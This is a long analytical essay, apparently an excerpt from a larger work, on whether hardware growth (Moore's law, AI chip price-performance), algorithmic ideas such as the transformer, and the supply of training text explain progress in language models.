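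Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need fewer examples to reach the same loss, which defenders of scaling can cite as evidence that scale itself makes learning more efficient. The best score on the Epoch index also rose by more than nine points in the seven months after the interview. But Sutskever later clarified that he expected scaling to keep bringing improvements while "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). Rising test scores are compatible with that view, because a model can do well on tests after far more practice than a person would need. If he is right, machines may still match people in language, but the date depends partly on when someone finds the missing idea, which can't be predicted from growth in computing power.

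## Was it Moore's law that supplied the computing power?

People use "Moore's law" to mean growth in transistor density (the number of transistors per unit area of chip), price-performance or training compute. *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) points out that the popular press also used the name for a combination of denser chips, faster transistors and better processor designs. For decades, transistor density, price-performance and training compute grew at similar rates, so confusing them did little harm. Their growth rates have since diverged, and anyone forecasting from "Moore's law" has to decide which trend to extend.

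### Why processors stopped getting faster

Shrinking a transistor used to make it both faster and cheaper. In the early 1970s, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why, and engineers call the relationship they found Dennard scaling. According to *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024), each new generation of manufacturing halved both the area of a transistor and the power it used. A chip maker could therefore put twice as many transistors on a chip of the same size without making it hotter.

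The power a transistor uses as it switches is proportional to C × V² × f. C is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), V is the voltage, and f is the clock frequency, or how many times a second the chip ticks. Suppose engineers shrink every length to 0.7 of what it was. Under Dennard scaling, capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7, and the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast:

- power per transistor: 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 = about 0.5
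- area per transistor: 0.7 × 0.7 = about 0.5

Each square millimetre uses the same power as before, although it holds twice as many transistors and each one switches 1.4 times as fast.

This stopped working in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage enough. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) explains that a transistor needs a minimum voltage, called the threshold, to switch on, and that some current leaks through it even when it is off. Lowering the threshold makes the leak worse. If the voltage stays the same, the same shrink leaves the power per transistor at 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, about the same as before, but in half the area, so each square millimetre gives off twice as much heat. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor because it would have needed awkward cooling, according to *Limits on Fundamental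 Limits to Computation* (2014).

Manufacturers began putting several simpler processors, or cores, on one chip instead. Extra cores finish a job sooner only if programmers can split it into parts that run at the same time. Multiple cores work very well for independent tasks, according to *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018), but designers still have to keep parts of a chip switched off to limit the heat. For computing in general, extra cores could not keep doubling processor performance every 18 to 24 months, as earlier improvements had.

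Neural networks happened to suit the new kind of chip because most of their computation is multiplying large grids of numbers, and thousands of small processors can each do part of a grid at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies such as NVIDIA first built to draw images for games, already worked this way. Since the mid-2000s, computing power has grown fastest for problems that split into many parallel pieces. Training a language model is one of these problems, but nobody could have learned that from transistor counts.

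### Transistors still shrink, but they barely get cheaper

In the classic period, each new generation cut the lengths on a chip by 30%, which doubled the density. The cost of a transistor fell by 20 to 30% a year, according to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*.

Transistor density now grows far more slowly. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips. Its newest generation, N2, fits about 15% more transistors into the same area than the previous generation, N3, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*. TSMC (2025) planned to start volume production of N2 late that year and to follow it in 2028 with A14, which will be more than 20% denser. TSMC (2026) plans to shrink the A14 design by 6% in 2029. Together, the two steps after N2 would make chips about 1.28 times as dense in four years, whereas doubling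 every two years would make them four times as dense. At the planned rate, density would take about eleven years to double.

N2 is often called a "2-nanometre" process, but such names no longer describe any real length. *The Node Is Nonsense* explains that most of the critical parts of a "7-nanometre" transistor are considerably larger than 7 nanometres. One nanometre is barely the width of five silicon atoms, so the names make transistors seem closer to the limit of shrinking than they are.

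TSMC also fits more transistors into each product by joining several chips in one package. A chip-printing machine can print only a limited area at a time. TSMC's largest packages now hold 5.5 times that area, and it plans to reach 14 times in 2028. Those packages would hold about two and a half times as much silicon as today's. That is a much bigger increase than the gain in density, but customers have to pay for the extra silicon.

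Moore's 1965 paper was about the cheapest way to make a component, and by that standard his law has more or less stopped. In 2023 Milind Shah of Google said that the cost of a transistor had not fallen since the 28-nanometre generation, which TSMC began to mass-produce in 2012. Zvi Or-Bach, who reported the talk and had said the same in 2014, runs a company that develops stacked chips, so the conclusion suits his business. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, was slightly more optimistic, estimating that TSMC's N3 process could increase density by 56% for 35% more money. That would lower the cost of each transistor by roughly 15%, the weakest improvement in more than fifty years.

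Whether N2 made transistors cheaper depends on prices that TSMC does not publish. TrendForce reports two sets of prices for a wafer, the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips. If an N2 wafer costs $30,000 and an N3 wafer $20,000, each transistor has become about 30% more expensive, because transistor density rose by only 15%. If an N3 wafer costs $25,000 to $27,000, the cost per transistor has hardly changed. Cadence, a company that sells chip-design software, reported a similar problem earlier in this debate, when every graph of rising costs came from a single report based on a model. The exact trend is uncertain, but neither set of N2 and N3 prices implies anything close to the old decline of 20 to 30% a year.

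### Why AI chips still improve

The price-performance of AI chips has nevertheless doubled slightly faster than every two years. Epoch AI took the combined peak speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and divided it by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. This ratio grew by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%, which means it doubled every 1.7 years.

Three years is a short time to measure a trend, and most of the gain came after mid-2024. Price-performance grew only 6% a year before then, and roughly doubled each year afterwards as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. But longer comparisons give similar rates. NVIDIA's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore 37 times as high, which is also growth of about 49% a year. *From AGI to ASI*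 (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth in computing power per dollar over the last six decades at about 1.5-fold a year. So Moore's law, in the loose sense of the name, still holds for AI chips, even though cheaper transistors no longer account for the improvement.

Designers have kept price-performance growing partly by building circuits that do one job. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied 102 chips that NVIDIA released between 2007 and 2025 and found that the speed of 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years. In 2017 NVIDIA added Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply two grids of numbers and add a third. A first-generation Tensor Core did this for 4-by-4 grids in one tick of the clock, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, while an ordinary core on these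 chips does one of each per tick. Tensor Cores and the 16-bit circuits that NVIDIA had introduced a year earlier together made 16-bit arithmetic about ten times as fast.

Gains like these multiply, so it makes sense to compare their contributions using logarithms, which count a tenfold gain as half of a hundredfold one. The speed of each year's best chip grew by 68.7% a year, or about 12,000-fold over the 18 years. On this scale, the tenfold gain from Tensor Cores and 16-bit circuits supplied about a quarter of that growth.

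Using shorter numbers also saves work. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, and neural networks tolerate the loss of precision well. NVIDIA's chips have gone from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues find it implausible that such gains can continue. They tracked each level of precision separately to avoid confusing shorter numbers with better chips. Epoch instead multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits, so halving the bits and doubling the speed doesn't count as progress.

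Specialised circuits may also run out of room, because designers fit them in partly by cutting back a chip's other abilities. Scientists need 64-bit numbers for accurate simulations, but the 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's best chips has fallen since its peak in 2022. Designers won't have much left to cut once a chip does little except multiply grids of short numbers.

Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. In Del Sozzo's data, memory size doubled every 3.29 years, and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory, doubled every 3.41 years. Over 18 years, the trends compound to a gain of about 6,000-fold in 16-bit arithmetic speed but only 40-fold in bandwidth.

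This matters for running a language model, because the chips have to read the parameters from memory each time they produce a token. A model with 175 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 350 gigabytes. If the memory can't deliver them fast enough, the arithmetic circuits sit idle. Companies reduce the waste by serving many users at once, so that each read of the parameters produces a token for every user. They also buy more memory, but that is expensive. *The Future of Memory* (2025) reports that the cost per byte of DRAM, the standard type of main memory, has been flat for over a decade. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

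### Where the growth in training compute came from

Before 2010, better hardware alone could explain the growth in training compute. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems. Training compute doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010, close to the pace of Moore's law, which suggests that researchers' spending per project stayed roughly the same.

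That estimate comes from only 19 systems, and it seems to conflict with Moravec's claim that the power available to a typical AI program did not grow from 1960 to 1990. Both could be right if the milestone systems ran on more powerful machines than the typical program, or ran for longer.

After 2010 the doubling time fell to about six months. Chips had not started to improve four times as fast. Companies had started to spend much more on training. Growth has continued at about this rate, while transistor density has slowed:

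| Trend | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, in its 1975 form | 41% | 2 years |
| Transistor density, as TSMC plans it for 2025 to 2029 | about 6% | about 11 years |
| Price-performance of AI chips since 2023 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Training compute of the largest language models since 2020 | 400% (fivefold) | 5.2 months |

The last row comes from Epoch AI, which puts the total growth since 2020 at about 10,000-fold. The calculation below shows how much of this the improvement in price-performance can explain:

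- each year: 5 = 1.49 from price-performance × 3.36 from everything else
- share of price-performance, in logarithms: log 1.49 / log 5 = about 25%
- over the whole period: 10,000 = about 10 from price-performance × about 1,000 from everything else
- time to grow 10,000-fold from price-performance alone: log 10,000 / log 1.49 = about 23 years, instead of just under six

Increased spending accounts for nearly all of "everything else". Epoch finds that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, close to the 3.36-fold rise that the calculation requires.

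The result is approximate, partly because the price-performance figure covers only 2023 to 2025. Across Epoch's interval for that figure, hardware's share ranges from 19 to 31%, and the estimate of 23 years ranges from 18 to 30. Epoch's measure also leaves out any gain from using shorter numbers. If developers doubled their operations per dollar by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, hardware would have supplied a factor of about 20 instead of 10, and its share would rise to about a third.

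Epoch AI has also divided the growth since 2018 without using prices. Each year, the chips in the largest training runs were 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and they ran them for 1.53 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for about 27% of the growth, additional chips for 40% and longer runs for a third. Newer chips cost more, so speed per chip is not the same as speed per dollar, but better hardware accounts for about a quarter of the growth by either method.

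Moore's law still mattered a great deal. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold a year, it grows almost 40-billion-fold in sixty years, and no budget could have replaced that growth. Decades of falling hardware prices meant that companies could afford to spend a thousand times more on computing. Cheaper chips may also have encouraged that spending by making each training run better value. Dividing up the growth with logarithms can't measure that effect.

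A forecaster in 2010 who knew how much computing GPT-4 would need, but relied on Moore's law alone to predict its date, would have been more than forty years too late. That year, researchers at Johns Hopkins University published a language model whose training took 5.4 × 10^16 FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimate. GPT-4's training took about 390 million times as much, which is between 28 and 29 doublings. At one doubling every two years, the 2010 budget would have paid for GPT-4's training in about 2067, but OpenAI released it in 2023.

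### How long can the growth last?

Epoch expects the current trends to continue through 2030. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, are less definite about AI progress over the same period. They find it plausible that progress will continue at its current rate, but also that it will slow or plateau, for example because of shortages of data or energy, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

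Spending can't keep growing 3.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, a developer that spends $1 billion on a training run this year would spend about $150 billion on one four years from now. In June 2026 Epoch projected that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or find new investors.

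So far they and others have found the money. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. After studying Anthropic's plans, Epoch concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

The supply of chips also limits the growth. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The computing power used in the largest training runs grows by about twice that factor, so the share of the world's new computing power they need about doubles each year. If the largest run needed 1% of the supply now, the largest run in six years would need 64%. Long before then, developers would have to take chips away from serving their customers.

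Developers can't keep making training runs longer either. Since 2020 the length of a run has grown 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods and overtake one who started earlier. Its central estimate is that runs will reach this limit in May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers will need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

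The electricity supply is harder to expand quickly. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the length of training runs grows 1.4-fold, operations per second have to grow about 3.6-fold. NVIDIA's best chips do about 55% more 16-bit operations per watt each year, so the power supply would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year. Today's largest data centres use close to a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. A data centre that kept up with this growth would need about 12 gigawatts in three years. At Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, it would cost over $450 billion to build.

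Under current construction plans, the largest data centres look likely to grow more slowly than training compute has. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, an NVIDIA chip from 2022, and Meta expects to have one with the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, capacity would slightly more than double each year. To maintain the trend in training compute, developers would probably have to spread each training run over several sites.

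Physical limits on chips are less urgent, though they are closer than they used to be. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025), which makes a case for replacing conventional silicon transistors with carbon nanotubes, cites an industry roadmap's forecast that the conventional design will reach a fundamental limit between about 2026 and 2028. This limit applies to one design and does not mean that chips will stop improving. TSMC has already changed the shape of its silicon transistors and has scheduled further gains up to 2029. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to take over at this point. Manufacturers now stack some chips, but even Or-Bach, whose company depends on the idea, says significant hurdles remain.

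An end to spending growth would probably change the trend more than any of the other limits. The table shows how long training compute would take to grow under different assumptions. The 20% figure in the last row is only an illustration of what might happen if the gains from specialised circuits ran out.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Time to grow 100-fold | Time to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
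| Current trend continues | 5-fold | 2.9 years | 5.7 years |
| Spending doubles each year, price-performance grows 49% | 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| Spending stays level, price-performance grows 49% | 1.49-fold | 11.5 years | 23 years |
| Spending stays level, price-performance grows 20% | 1.2-fold | 25 years | 51 years |

By Hoffmann's formula, halving the part of a model's loss that training can remove takes roughly a hundred times as much training compute. At the current rate, training compute grows that much about every three years. With level budgets it would take more than eleven years, although better methods would shorten that. Progress could therefore slow to a quarter of its speed while the hardware trend continued, because investors had decided that the next training run wasn't worth the money.

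## How much of the progress came from ideas?

Most of the growth in computing power since 2010 came from spending, but spending doesn't explain how researchers knew what to do with that power. John McCarthy thought that such knowledge was scarcer than computing power. In 1976 he doubted that Moravec's millionfold increase was necessary, and he still held that view three decades later. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

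McCarthy reasoned that a program has only the abilities its designers understand well enough to build in, so if a computer needs a huge amount of calculation to match a person, the designers must have missed an efficient way of doing the task. In chess, his example, people split a position into parts, study each part and then work out how the parts affect each other. Chess programs treated the board as a whole, and Deep Blue made up for this by doing many millions of times as much computation. McCarthy compared chess programmers to geneticists who breed fruit flies for racing when they should be studying inheritance.

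In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) asked whether there was a Moore's law for AI and answered "No." He thought human-level AI would probably take fundamental new ideas, so it might be five years away or five hundred. He didn't expect it to come from a further thousandfold increase in speed or from bigger neural networks.

### Does software improve as steadily as hardware?

In 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves applied similar reasoning to Kurzweil's forecast that machines would far surpass human intelligence by 2045. The research group AI Impacts sets out their argument step by step in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and to get the software, people must understand the brain, copy it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Even copying requires knowing how the parts behave. But scientific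 understanding grows irregularly, and in brain science each level turns out to be more complicated than the last, so nobody should expect that understanding to keep pace with chips.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen and Greaves had ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. He believed the relevant understanding was growing exponentially too. His best example was a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. He also argued that there is a limit to how complicated the brain's design can be, because it has to fit in the genome, which he said compresses to about 50 million bytes.

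The genome argument limits how long the missing program has to be, but a short program can still take a long time to find. The planning example shows that algorithms can improve faster than hardware, though Kurzweil chose an unusually good case. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of many other problems. On the same general type of planning problem, better algorithms made programs only 9 times as fast between about 2001 and 2020, while hardware made them 20 times as fast. A survey of more than 100 families of algorithms found that 30 to 43% had improved faster than hardware on moderately large problems, but many others had stagnated.

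So software doesn't follow one curve, and in 2011 neither side had measured how fast it was improving. AI Impacts thought Allen and Greaves had given too little evidence that progress was slow. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* also criticizes Kurzweil's book for arguing that software would develop fast without comparing its speed to hardware's or giving it in years.

### How machine translation stalled and recovered

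Machine translation is a useful test because people worked on it for decades while computers improved. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated more than sixty Russian sentences using 250 words and six rules of grammar. Twelve years later the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised the American agencies that paid for the research, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation, and the agencies cut most of the funding.

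Computers improved enormously through the 1970s and 1980s, but translation programs still relied on dictionaries and grammar rules written by hand. The US Air Force began using one such program, Systran, in 1970 for rough translations of Russian. A Canadian program called METEO translated weather bulletins from 1977, which was feasible because bulletins use few words and repeat the same sentence patterns. Neither program translated general text well. Faster computers could apply the existing rules more quickly, but people still had to write the missing ones.

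This is good evidence against expecting hardware to be enough. It is weaker evidence that hardware was irrelevant, because the ALPAC report also drove away money and people, and the field might have recovered sooner if it had kept them.

In the late 1980s Peter Brown and his colleagues at IBM tried something different. To translate a French sentence, their program looked for the English sentence with the highest value of

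P(English) × P(French, given the English)

The first factor is the probability that someone would write that English sentence, and the second is the probability that a translator would turn it into the French one. For "J'ai faim", the word-for-word "I have hunger" scores well on the second factor but badly on the first, because English speakers rarely write it. "I am hungry" scores better overall. Nobody had to write a rule for "hungry", because the program estimated both factors by counting, using English text for the first and the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament for the second.

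In a small test of statistical translation in 1990, only about half the translations were acceptable, but the method improved with more text and more computing power. Google replaced Systran with its own statistical system in 2006 and 2007. In 2016 it switched to neural networks, which it said cut errors by about 60% in several major languages.

The idea behind this recovery dates from 1949, when Warren Weaver suggested using statistics for translation. Brown and colleagues wrote in 1990 that researchers had soon given up on it, but that computers were by then about 100,000 times as fast as in 1950 and large amounts of text were available in digital form. The idea was of little use for forty years because the machines were too slow, and faster machines did little for people writing translation rules by hand.

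### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, generalized from histories like this in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), arguing that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin. In his account, researchers first build their own knowledge of a subject into a program. This helps at once and is satisfying, but progress then levels off. Eventually somebody overtakes them with a general method, usually search or learning, that keeps improving as computing gets cheaper. The lesson is bitter because the researchers who lose are often experts in the subject. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

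Sutton claimed that the valuable ideas are those that let a program benefit from more computing power. This contradicts McCarthy, who treated heavy computation as a sign of poor understanding and expected researchers to replace it with something more efficient.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), that human ingenuity was still involved but now went into designing the networks. For example, people designed image-recognition networks to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in a picture, so the networks don't have to learn this separately for every position. The winning systems therefore contain human knowledge too, though much less than the rule-based ones did.

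Sutton's argument also has a selection problem, because all his examples are successes. McCarthy's 2007 article describes genetic programming, in which a computer combines random programs and keeps the fittest over millions of generations. This method is about as general and computationally demanding as a method can be, but nobody has used it to produce a fluent program. So Sutton's lesson is a good guide to which kinds of method have tended to last, but we can't use it to identify the next such method or predict when someone will find it.

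### Measuring the contribution of algorithms

Ho and colleagues tried to measure how much of the progress came from ideas, which Allen and Kurzweil had not done. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on predicting text from Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They then added a term for the year to Hoffmann's formula for the loss, so that each parameter and each token counts for more every year, at a constant rate, as methods improve. They chose the rates that best fitted the data.

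By this estimate, the training compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The doubling time in Moore's law is 24 months. Ho and colleagues extrapolated that better algorithms helped as much between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. The computing power that developers used grew about a millionfold over the same years. Multiplied together, the two gains equal a 22-billion-fold increase, and algorithms supplied about 42% of it on a logarithmic scale.

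Algorithms accounted for a smaller share of the progress in a second calculation. It estimated how much each factor had improved the models' predictions, rather than comparing multipliers, and averaged the estimates over every order in which the factors could have been added. Larger models and more text accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement, and for about 93% between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3.

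Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive, and there are good reasons to treat it carefully:

- No comparison in their data shows a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold.
- Better methods and bigger budgets arrived together, as they did in chess, so a statistical model can easily confuse them.
- Cleaner training text counts as a better algorithm, because the model can't separate the two.
- The formula assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of computing power for a small model as for a large one.

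The last assumption turns out to matter most.

### Improvements that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They date the gain to 2012–2023 and estimate that raw computing power grew ten-millionfold over the decade. They replaced the improved parts of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more training compute it needed to reach the same loss.

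Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. They also overlapped. Multiplying the individual savings gives 21.7, but all the changes together, including the switch to transformers, saved only a factor of 7.9. The researchers then added estimates from other studies for things they hadn't tested:

- measured improvements: 7.9
- running only part of the network for each token: about 2
- better training text: about 3
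- better ways of splitting text into tokens: about 1.6
- total: 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 = about 76

That left a factor of about 290 unexplained. To explain it, they trained models of different sizes to check whether any improvement became more valuable as training compute increased, and found that the transformer did. Before 2017, most leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. A transformer can look back at the earlier tokens directly.

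In the experiments, halving the part of the loss that training can remove took about 1,700 times as much computing power for a transformer and about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM. (Hoffmann's much larger models, trained on different text, needed only about 100 times as much.) The transformer's advantage therefore grew as the loss fell. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

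The other change that depends on scale is the correction of Kaplan's advice on dividing a training budget between parameters and text. The old and new advice nearly agree for models of the size Kaplan's team had tested, but the cost of following the old advice grows with the budget. Gundlach and colleagues extended both trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Saving in training compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
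|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Dividing the budget better | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. The estimate of 22,000 is still 6.5 times the reconstructed total, perhaps because the reconstruction leaves out better text and tokenizers, or because one of the two estimates is wrong.

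The exact numbers are uncertain. The largest model tested had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. Using 6 × N × D, I estimate that its training took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extend the trend to more than 60,000 times as much compute. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, and one way of doing the calculation gives a far wider range. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The figure for dividing the compute budget between parameters and training tokens uses Hoffmann's original constants, which fitted the data badly.

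The central finding is more robust, because the two changes still made up most of the gain when the researchers varied the slopes, and their small-scale measurements don't depend on the extrapolation. But the study stops at 2023, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning and longer reasoning follow the same pattern.

### Why "hardware or ideas" is partly a false choice

If an idea saves proportionally more computing power at larger scales, its value depends on how much computing power you have. For someone training models with 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have cut the computing power needed by a factor of only about 20, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over ten years. For a company using 10^22 FLOP, the same ideas cut it by a factor of thousands. Any estimate of the transformer's contribution therefore has to specify the scale.

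By Gundlach's estimates, an LSTM would have needed about 1,300 times as much computing power to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The total, 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, is close to what OpenAI used for GPT-4. With training compute growing fivefold a year, developers who kept using LSTMs would have been about four and a half years behind. So the ideas sped up progress considerably, even though most of their benefit appeared only because budgets grew.

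The measured rate of progress in algorithms therefore also depends on which design is used as the baseline. If developers invented nothing new from now on but kept training larger transformers, their algorithms would seem to improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who extends the historical trend in algorithmic efficiency may be counting growth in computing power twice.

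If the largest gains from methods come only with larger budgets, those gains would also slow if spending levelled off. Researchers might also overlook an idea as important as the transformer, because such an idea can look unremarkable in a small experiment. People still have to think of new methods, but hardware makes good ones easier to recognise and more useful. In that limited sense, there is some support for the premise that methods follow hardware.

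### Could a computer from 1997 have done it?

McCarthy's claim was about programs nobody had written, so it is hard to test. But we can at least test it against the method that worked. The fastest computer of 1997 was ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico:

- training GPT-3: 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens = about 3 × 10^23 FLOP
- speed of ASCI Red: about 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s
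- time needed: 3 × 10^23 / 1.5 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^11 seconds, or over 6,000 years

Even this is generous to McCarthy, since his "30 years ago" meant about 1977. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer then, had a top speed of about 1.6 × 10^8 FLOP/s and would have needed some 60 million years.

Researchers in 1997 could not have built GPT-3 even with complete instructions. So ideas were not the only thing missing, at least for the one approach that has produced fluent machines.

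Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it. GPT-3 needs about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so ASCI Red at full speed could have produced about four tokens a second, roughly the pace of speech. Its memory of nearly 600 gigabytes could have held GPT-3's parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes. A more recent model with 8 billion parameters could have written about 90 tokens a second on the same machine. In this sense McCarthy was right about 1997, because a computer of that year was fast enough to produce fluent text if someone had had the program. But the only known way to make the program required far more computing power than the world's fastest computer could supply. He was less right about 1977, because the Cray-1 had at most 8 megabytes of memory, about a two-thousandth of what even the 8-billion-parameter model needs.

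None of this rules out a much more efficient way of training. To finish within a year on ASCI Red, a method would have to be over 6,000 times as efficient as GPT-3's. If Ho's trend continued from 2020, methods would become that efficient in about nine years. But a year on ASCI Red provides only 5 × 10^19 FLOP, and Gundlach's results suggest that recent ideas help much less at that scale than at the frontier.

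Comparing machines with children doesn't settle the question either. If a brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, it performs about 1.6 × 10^23 operations in its first five years, about half of what GPT-3's training took. ASCI Red would have needed over 3,000 years to do as many. If a brain does only 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, ASCI Red would have needed 34 years. Children also learn to walk, see and handle objects in those years, so language must account for only part of the total. And nobody knows whether a brain is close to the most efficient learner possible.

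## Is there enough text to learn from?

The data objection to the hardware argument is that Moore's law increases computing power but not the supply of text. In Hoffmann's formula for the loss, the penalty for limited text shrinks only if the amount of text grows. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that text on the web grows 3% a year, while the computing power spent on next-token training quadruples each year. After ten years at those rates, there would be about a third more text and about a million times as much computing power.

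A defender of the hardware argument can point out that cheap computers are a large part of why so many people write online. But it is hard to see how better hardware could bring about another such increase in text, because people who already own a computer don't write faster on a better one.

### Early evidence that text mattered

In 2001 hundreds of billions of words were online, but most researchers still trained their language programs on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, trained theirs on a thousand times as many. They hid words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than", and had programs choose the right one from the surrounding words. Nobody had to mark the answers by hand, because the original text supplied them. Language models also learn from answers supplied by the text itself.

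Banko and Brill trained four simple learning methods on up to a billion words. Each tenfold increase in text raised accuracy by a similar amount, and none of the methods had levelled off. Increasing the text from a million words to a billion cut the error rate from 3.8% to 1.2% for "then" and "than", and from 18% to 10% for "among" and "between". They suggested that researchers put more effort into building large training sets and less into comparing methods on small ones. But a reply, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, reports that the estimated frequencies of some words had still not settled after a billion words.

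In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued that translation and speech recognition had become the field's biggest successes because people do these tasks every day and leave the results behind for programs to learn from. In 2006 Google had released word counts from a trillion words of web pages, which were full of spelling mistakes but a million times larger than the collection Norvig's generation had started with. They thought that so much text could contain a complete model of some tasks, "if only we knew how to extract the model from the data". McCarthy had written almost the same thing about computers in 2007.

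Chinchilla was trained in 2022 on 1.4 trillion tokens, only slightly more than a trillion words. Google therefore had about enough text to train it sixteen years earlier. For most of that time, computing power and methods were lacking, and text has become the likely bottleneck only because they caught up.

### How much text is there?

GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens in 2020 and Llama 3 from 15 trillion in 2024, a fiftyfold increase in four years. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the stock of public, human-written text good enough for training is about 300 trillion tokens, or twenty times Llama 3's training set. The 90% interval is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The paper gives an 80% chance that developers will be using all of this text at some point between 2026 and 2032.

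When the text runs out depends on how developers divide their computing power between parameters and text. If training compute grows fivefold a year and developers increase both equally, they need about 2.2 times as much text each year, the square root of five. At that rate, the amount they need grows twentyfold in just under four years, reaching the limit in early 2028. Villalobos and colleagues also arrived at 2028 for this case. But developers often use more text than that. If they use five times the balanced ratio of text to parameters, the text runs out in 2027. At an extreme ratio of a hundred times, it would have run out in 2025.

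The same group had predicted in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024, but two findings changed their minds. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to be at least as good for training as books and scientific papers, which raised their estimate of the stock fivefold. Models could also learn from the same text several times, which raised it by another factor of two to five. People had written hardly any more text in the two years between forecasts, but the predicted date moved four years later because researchers had learned to use more of the existing text.

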